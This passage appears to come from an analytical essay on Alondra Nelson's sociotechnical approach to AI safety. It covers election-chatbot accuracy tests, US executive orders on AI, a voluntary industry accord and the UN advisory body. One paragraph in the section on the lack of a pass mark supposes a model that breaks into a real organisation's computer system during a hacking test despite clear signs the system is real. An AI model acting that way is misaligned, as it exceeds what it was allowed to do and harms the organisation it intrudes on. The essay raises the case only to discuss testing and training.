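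Nerlich supports the proposal but thinks public participation will be harder than it was in genetics. Most people can picture DNA as a code and gene editing as snipping. In AI, developers make many of the important choices by setting mathematical objectives, which the system learns to meet through calculations that few people can follow. Public engagement has so far mostly dealt with how people use AI and left the mathematics to experts.

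Nelson told Green that people stay out of these discussions because others tell them the subject is too complex, and she considers that a huge obstacle. She has a point, because a parent can say what a chatbot should do when a teenager mentions suicide without knowing calculus. But Nerlich's problem still applies, because someone has to turn the parent's answer into a training objective, and the parent can't easily check that the finished model's behavior matches it.

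### Testing chatbots on elections

Nelson and Angwin's AI Democracy Projects tried out a sociotechnical test of AI models in January 2024. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the method is still a useful example.

Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes how the organisers brought together more than 40 people, including state and local election officials from both main parties, AI researchers and journalists. The organisers wanted questions a voter might ask, not ones meant to trick the models, and took many from election offices' web pages. Software sent each question to five models: GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Teams of two to six people then checked the answers and voted on whether each was inaccurate, harmful, incomplete or biased.

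The analysis covered 26 questions and 130 answers. Majorities of the raters judged 50% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with 19% of its answers judged inaccurate, but it gave the wrong answer that Texas voters could wear a MAGA hat to the polls, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Four of the five models gave the wrong answer that voters in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before an election, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

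The sample was small, the raters could see which model had written each answer, and they struggled to agree on what "biased" meant. On one team only the election officials voted, apparently because the others felt they knew too little. Meta called the results "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2 through an interface for software developers, whereas the public would use Meta's own chatbot. The objection is stronger against a sociotechnical test, which is meant to examine AI in its real setting. The project also observed no voters, so it could not show whether a wrong answer had kept anyone from voting.

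Later tests reported in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, but none from either in early 2026. Many of the accurate answers were still incomplete, and ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website only 39.4% of the time.

Bigger tests before the November 2026 midterms found more problems. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reported significant gaps between English and Spanish answers in a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could have misled a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by NPR. Claude was wrong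 about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for *The Washington Post* with addresses from every county in the country. The chatbots failed to name the voter's congressional district in 48% of cases, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong.

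These tests used different questions and counted errors differently, so their results don't form a trend. But within the same year, ChatGPT made no errors in one test and got one answer in ten wrong in another, which shows how much an error-free score depends on what the testers ask. That supports Nelson's case for letting people who know the subject choose the questions.

In April 2026 Nelson published the book *Auditing AI* with a group of co-authors called the Marquand House Collective. In *Field Theory*, an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, Nelson (2026) cites the election study as evidence that society needs independent evaluation led by humans, and argues that AI systems are hard to examine largely because secrecy is profitable. If so, better testing methods will achieve little unless companies also give outsiders access.

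### Extinction risk

Nelson includes extinction among the risks of AI, but her comments on it are mostly about how it is communicated. She told Green that companies had released a powerful product and then announced that "we're all going to be extinct". She thinks well-meaning scientists did not foresee how much fear and distrust this would cause. She may be right about the effect on the public, but that doesn't determine whether the danger is real. If it is, the scientists had good reason to speak, even if they did so clumsily.

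Other evidence suggests that she takes the possibility of extinction seriously. The notes from the June 2023 panel list it alongside bias, misinformation and disruption to work. Nelson told Green that she had deliberately included people worried about existential risk in her working group. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* lists her as a contributor to the May 2024 interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Her role there is advisory, so it does not commit her to everything in the report, and none of this evidence shows how likely she thinks extinction is.

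Lazar has gone further. In an essay summarised in MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, Lazar and two AI researchers, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, argue that the risk comes from the people in a position to control AI and not directly from AI itself. Nelson did not co-write the essay. A sociotechnical approach does not require that view either, since the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which cites the *Science* editorial, explicitly includes work on the risks of superintelligence.

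Broadening AI safety in this way may weaken political support for it. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported that someone who attended a meeting of White House AI advisers worried that conservatives may come to see all of AI safety as "woke AI" if the term covers content moderation as well as bioweapons. Preventing bioweapons involves political choices too, such as who may use the most capable models, but it has supporters in both parties who might not support the rest of a broader safety agenda.

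### The lack of a pass mark

The most serious objection to thick alignment is that it has no procedure and no standard for passing. Geertz could go on describing a village indefinitely, but a company has to decide whether to release its product. *Thin alignment can't solve thick problems*, an essay that defends a similar idea using the philosophy of Bernard Williams, concedes that thick alignment is "less easily formalized". A company could hold workshops with parents and therapists, publish a summary and release the same chatbot, and no one could show from Nelson's definition that it had failed. The 99% threshold in the narrow test is crude, but it does define what counts as failing.

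The election project is a partial answer. Its raters knew the subject, chose realistic questions and could still measure error rates, so a thick inquiry can lead to a measurable standard for a particular use. Someone would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable for that use, and do the same for thousands of others.

A model can also misbehave regardless of the social setting. Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into computer systems, and tells the model that everything it can reach is a simulation. But a misconfiguration connects the test to the internet, and the model breaks into a real organisation's system despite clear signs that the system is real.

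Nelson's approach is good at finding failures like this misconfiguration. People designed the test, gave the model false information and did not notice the mistake, all of which an evaluation of the model alone would miss. But correcting the set-up would leave the model just as likely to ignore the same signs the next time somebody made a mistake. Changing that takes technical work on the model's training, and engineers need a test with a clear result to know whether it worked. A thick inquiry could help them design the test by showing which mistakes people are likely to make, but it could not replace the training.

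## Nelson's case for public governance of AI, in the United States and at the United Nations

A company can choose to test its models more thoroughly, or a government can require it to. A common argument against requiring it is that legislators may need years to pass a law, while AI companies release new models every few months, so any rule would be out of date by the time it applied.

Nelson answered this argument in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025), an essay for the engineering quarterly *The Bridge*. She thinks the lag is partly a business strategy. Some technology firms arrange their business so that existing rules seem not to apply to it (regulatory arbitrage), then describe the resulting gap as a natural effect of fast innovation.

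Her main example is ridesharing. Uber and Lyft carried passengers for money, as taxis do, but argued that their technology put the service in an entirely new category that needed different legal treatment. Officials did not always accept this argument. In Utah, drivers received tickets and large fines until the companies met statewide requirements such as background checks and liability insurance. New York's system of taxi permits, called medallions, gave the city legal grounds to resist Uber for a time.

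The example shows that a firm can benefit from making the law look outdated, but not that the law is always adequate. New York's medallion system also limited the number of taxis, which protected medallion owners, so passengers had some reason to welcome a company that ignored the limit. The comparison also fits some AI products better than others. A chatbot that falsely claims to be a licensed therapist is doing something the law already covers, much as Uber was. A model that can find hundreds of unknown flaws in banking software has no such obvious predecessor.

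### Three ways to keep up

Nelson says governments can keep up in three ways. The quickest is to apply existing law. In 2022, for instance, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, explained how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. Governments can also write new law, as California did in 2024 when its governor signed 18 AI-related bills, including measures on election deepfakes. He vetoed the most widely debated bill, on the safety of the most advanced models. Lastly, governments can issue rules in numbered versions, as software companies do with their products, and revise them as they learn. Her model is the framework that NIST published as version 1.0.

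Existing law works quickly only if somebody enforces it. By January 2026, Nelson was listing the same commission among the agencies whose AI work the Trump administration had shut down or constrained. It is also easier to issue new versions of voluntary guidance like NIST's than of law, because a company facing a fine needs to know which version it broke, and frequent revisions would make that harder.

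There is also a case for waiting to legislate. Nobody can forecast a new technology well, and an early statute may preserve a wrong guess or favour the large firms that helped to write it. Courts can instead apply general law to each dispute as it arises. But courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, which is a serious drawback when that person is a teenager talking to a chatbot.

### The speech at the Élysée Palace

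On 10 February 2025 Nelson spoke at a dinner that President Macron gave for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The guests included J.D. Vance, the US vice president. In *Three Fallacies* (2025), as Nelson called the speech, she described three mistakes that people make about AI in good faith:

1. *The purpose of AI is efficiency and scale.* Nelson replied that these are functions of AI, and that knowing what AI can do does not tell anyone whom it should serve. She said its purpose is people.
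2. *AI requires a trade-off between safety and progress, competition and collaboration, or rights and innovation.* Nelson called each of these a false choice. Environmental standards drove the development of catalytic converters, and aviation rules produced safer aircraft.
3. *AI will inevitably bring great public benefits.* Nelson replied that the benefits are not built into the technology and that markets alone will not produce them. Democratic institutions, civil society and the people affected have to bring them about.

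The first reply is a statement of values, and few people would dispute the third. The second matters most for policy, but two examples are not enough to support it. Clean-air rules worked well because regulators could measure exhaust emissions and set a limit that manufacturers then competed to meet. AI evaluators cannot yet measure safety with that confidence, as Nelson's own working group admitted in 2023. Worthwhile rules can also have drawbacks. If a company holds a medical model back for three months of testing, patients wait three months for any benefit it brings.

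Vance took the opposite view the next day, saying that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's final statement, which 60 countries had agreed to. Both had signed the statements from the two earlier summits in the series.

### Deregulation or rearrangement

In January 2026 Nelson published "The mirage of AI deregulation" in *Science*. She explained the argument that month in a panel discussion, Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026). The Trump administration said that it was clearing away red tape and leaving AI companies to innovate. Nelson agreed that it had cut some rules but thought the description was wrong, because the government was still steering AI through channels that people do not usually call regulation:

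- The government had bought stakes in companies such as the chipmaker Intel.
- It was using tariffs, export controls and deals with other countries to control supplies of chips and of the minerals that go into them.
- It was restricting visas, including for people who might be AI researchers.
- It was choosing which AI research to fund.
- It kept trying to preempt state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law or policy. An attempt to do this in the 2025 budget bill had failed.

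Nelson calls this a rearrangement of regulation. Her main concern is accountability. When an agency writes a formal rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments and can expect a challenge in court. Nelson says the new methods lack these checks and depend on the president's discretion. She asks who decided that the government should hold a "golden share", a stake with special powers over a company. She fears that people who believe the government has stepped back will stop watching what it does.

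She overstated parts of this. She said the administration was intervening in AI more aggressively than any administration in a generation had on any issue, but in 2009 the federal government owned most of General Motors. Some of the methods on her list are also still subject to the courts. For example, officials who want to strike down a state law have to persuade a judge.

A more basic objection is that lifting duties from developers is deregulation in the ordinary sense of the word. Trump did this when he revoked Biden's executive order, which included reporting duties. Critics of that policy also call it deregulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attacks the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight to win an AI race.

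Nelson and her critics are partly measuring different things. She asks how much the government shapes the industry, which is clearly a great deal, while they ask what companies owe the public. If Washington buys shares in a chipmaker, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program gains no right to an explanation. The government can intervene more in the industry while requiring less of it, and "rearrangement" is a misleading word for lowering those requirements.

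### The "One Rule" order

The December 2025 order against state AI laws, which Trump had promised as a "One Rule" order, illustrates both changes. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gives federal officials several ways to pressure the states in the meantime.

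The order required the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose part of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed, and other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws. Two independent commissions were to consider whether federal rules on disclosure and deception could override state ones. White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, most aspects of data centres and the state's own use of AI. The order does not extend these exceptions to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

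A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so each of these steps needs a court, an agency or Congress to complete it. But the funding conditions could work without any of them, because a state that needs the money may drop a law that would have survived in court. This supports Nelson's point about pressure that is hard to see and contest.

In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the administration argued that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills and that a start-up would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of rules. It also argued that American firms would face restrictions that their foreign competitors did not, and that China could catch up. The order adds that some states were regulating business beyond their borders, and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination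 might force models to give false results.

The argument against a patchwork of state rules is serious. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. But most bills never become law, so 1,000 bills are a poor measure of the burden. The argument also supports any single national standard, including a strict one. The order was meant to remove state rules before Congress had agreed on a replacement.

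The International Center for Law & Economics, which favours lighter regulation, proposed a narrower version to OSTP. Congress would preempt state laws on how developers design, train and validate models, following the example of the 1978 law that deregulated airlines. States would keep laws, such as consumer protection laws, that apply regardless of the technology a business uses. This would leave Nelson's first method, existing law, largely intact but remove much of the second, because a state could no longer require a developer to test a model before selling it.

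By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Members of both parties in Congress had circulated a draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt some state laws. California, New York and other states continued to legislate.

### The federal measures of 2026

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 about the most advanced models is a harder test of Nelson's thesis. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The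 scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models.

Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier text of the order. PBS reported that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Nelson, who discussed the order in NPR's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026), said the earlier text had asked for 90 days.

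Nelson called the order "a move in the right direction" and something of a sea change, but said it was not regulation. She regretted that the public would learn nothing about the test results, even in outline. She also doubted the preview would add much. Anthropic had already chosen to release its Claude Mythos model slowly because the model could find security flaws so quickly, and a voluntary scheme still relies on companies to come forward. She said the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute had offered the same kind of preview.

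Her two positions are hard to reconcile, because a voluntary preview was a small addition if the government had been steering AI with a heavy hand all along. The best way to do so is to separate industrial policy from safety. The administration had intervened heavily to help American firms grow but had said it would leave safety to them, so the June order did mark a change on safety. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) likewise describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before release.

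RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026), which attacks the order from the side of industry, shares Nelson's concern about the discretion the order gives officials. It complains that the text does not specify which models it covers, how officials will judge them or how they will choose trusted partners. The author fears that officials will use this freedom to hold companies back. Nelson objects to the same gaps, but her worry is that nobody outside will be able to check what officials do.

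On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised independent audits and protection against their systems gaining unauthorized access, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) adds that the companies agreed to internal monitoring and oversight by their own boards, and that the accord is not legally binding. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

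The accord supports Nelson's complaint about accountability better than her claim of heavy intervention. A president and a group of executives settled the terms without public notice or a comment period, as she would have predicted. But the companies police themselves, which is not heavy intervention. In December, Reuters reported, the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The audits may be good, but the accord gives the public no way to enforce the promise.

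### The United Nations advisory body

Nelson has also worked on governance beyond the United States, as one of the 39 members of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government minister for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the members to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements. They had no power to make rules, so Nelson's position was much the same as it had been at OSTP.

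Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. The members had looked at seven prominent international agreements and initiatives on AI and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. They made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel to assess what is known about AI
- a regular policy dialogue among governments
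- an exchange to bring together technical standards
- a network to train people in countries with little AI expertise
- a global fund to give those countries access to computing power and data
- a framework for governing the data used to train AI
- a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

The members considered an international agency with powers of its own and decided not to recommend one yet. They issued the report jointly, so none of these ideas can be credited to Nelson personally.

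UN member states adopted two of the seven proposals, the panel and the dialogue, in recognisable form. They endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact within days of the report, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. Governments required that summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe a danger but not tell any country what to do about it. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Member states did much less about the fund, only asking the Secretary-General in the compact to suggest options for voluntary financing.

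The United States opposes the whole approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who now runs Nelson's old office, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

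This objection to the panel is weak because its forty scientists may not recommend a policy and so cannot control anything. The objection is stronger against what Guterres has proposed since. In November 2026 he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Overseers need access to companies, and many of the most important companies are American. Without the US government's consent, overseers would probably see only what the companies chose to show them.

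### Who gets to decide the future

Nelson spoke more broadly about "futures and about who gets to build them" in a lecture for Tech Policy Press and Georgetown Law's Privacy Center on 22 October 2026. Hendrix and Tucker (2026) published the transcript as *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*. She began with manifestos by technology investors and companies, which she had been studying with three collaborators for 18 months.

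Her first example was "What Happened to the Future", the manifesto of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped launch. Nelson finds in it the mood of mourning she considers typical of manifestos. The investors recall the Ford Nucleon, a 1958 design for a car with a small nuclear reactor, and Arthur C. Clarke's expectation in 1968 that people would soon book commercial flights into space. In Nelson's summary, they believe such things never arrived because "we" lost our nerve.

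The word "we" leaves out people who did not want reactors in traffic. They may have judged the risk correctly rather than lost their nerve. Since her early essay on the digital divide, Nelson has been interested in people who turn a technology down, and in Paris she asked for the "meaningful involvement" of those whose lives AI could transform.

She gave examples of such involvement at the Data & Society panel. Residents of Northern Virginia and New Jersey had challenged data centres over electricity prices, and the issue had become part of New Jersey's election for governor. Hollywood writers had gone on strike partly over AI and bargained over its use in their work. Nelson thinks people find it easier to take part once they see AI as a chain of mines, power stations, data centres and jobs, because the chain includes places where they already have a say.

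Wide participation takes time. The June order allows the government 30 days with a new model, which is too short for a public consultation, and a delay can be dangerous if a rival is about to release something similar. Participation can also reduce the role of expertise. Residents can judge how a data centre affects their bills, but few people could tell whether a test of hacking ability is sound, and publishing the test for comment might help attackers. As with the Blueprint, the people who respond to a consultation may not represent the wider public.

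These drawbacks are greatest when a decision is urgent and technical. They are much smaller for questions that officials can ask in advance, such as which harms would justify holding a model back, or whether companies should sell artificial companions to children. Officials could consult widely on those questions before the next model arrives, leave the 30 days of testing to specialists, and publish an outline of the results. The June order does not provide for the consultation or the outline.
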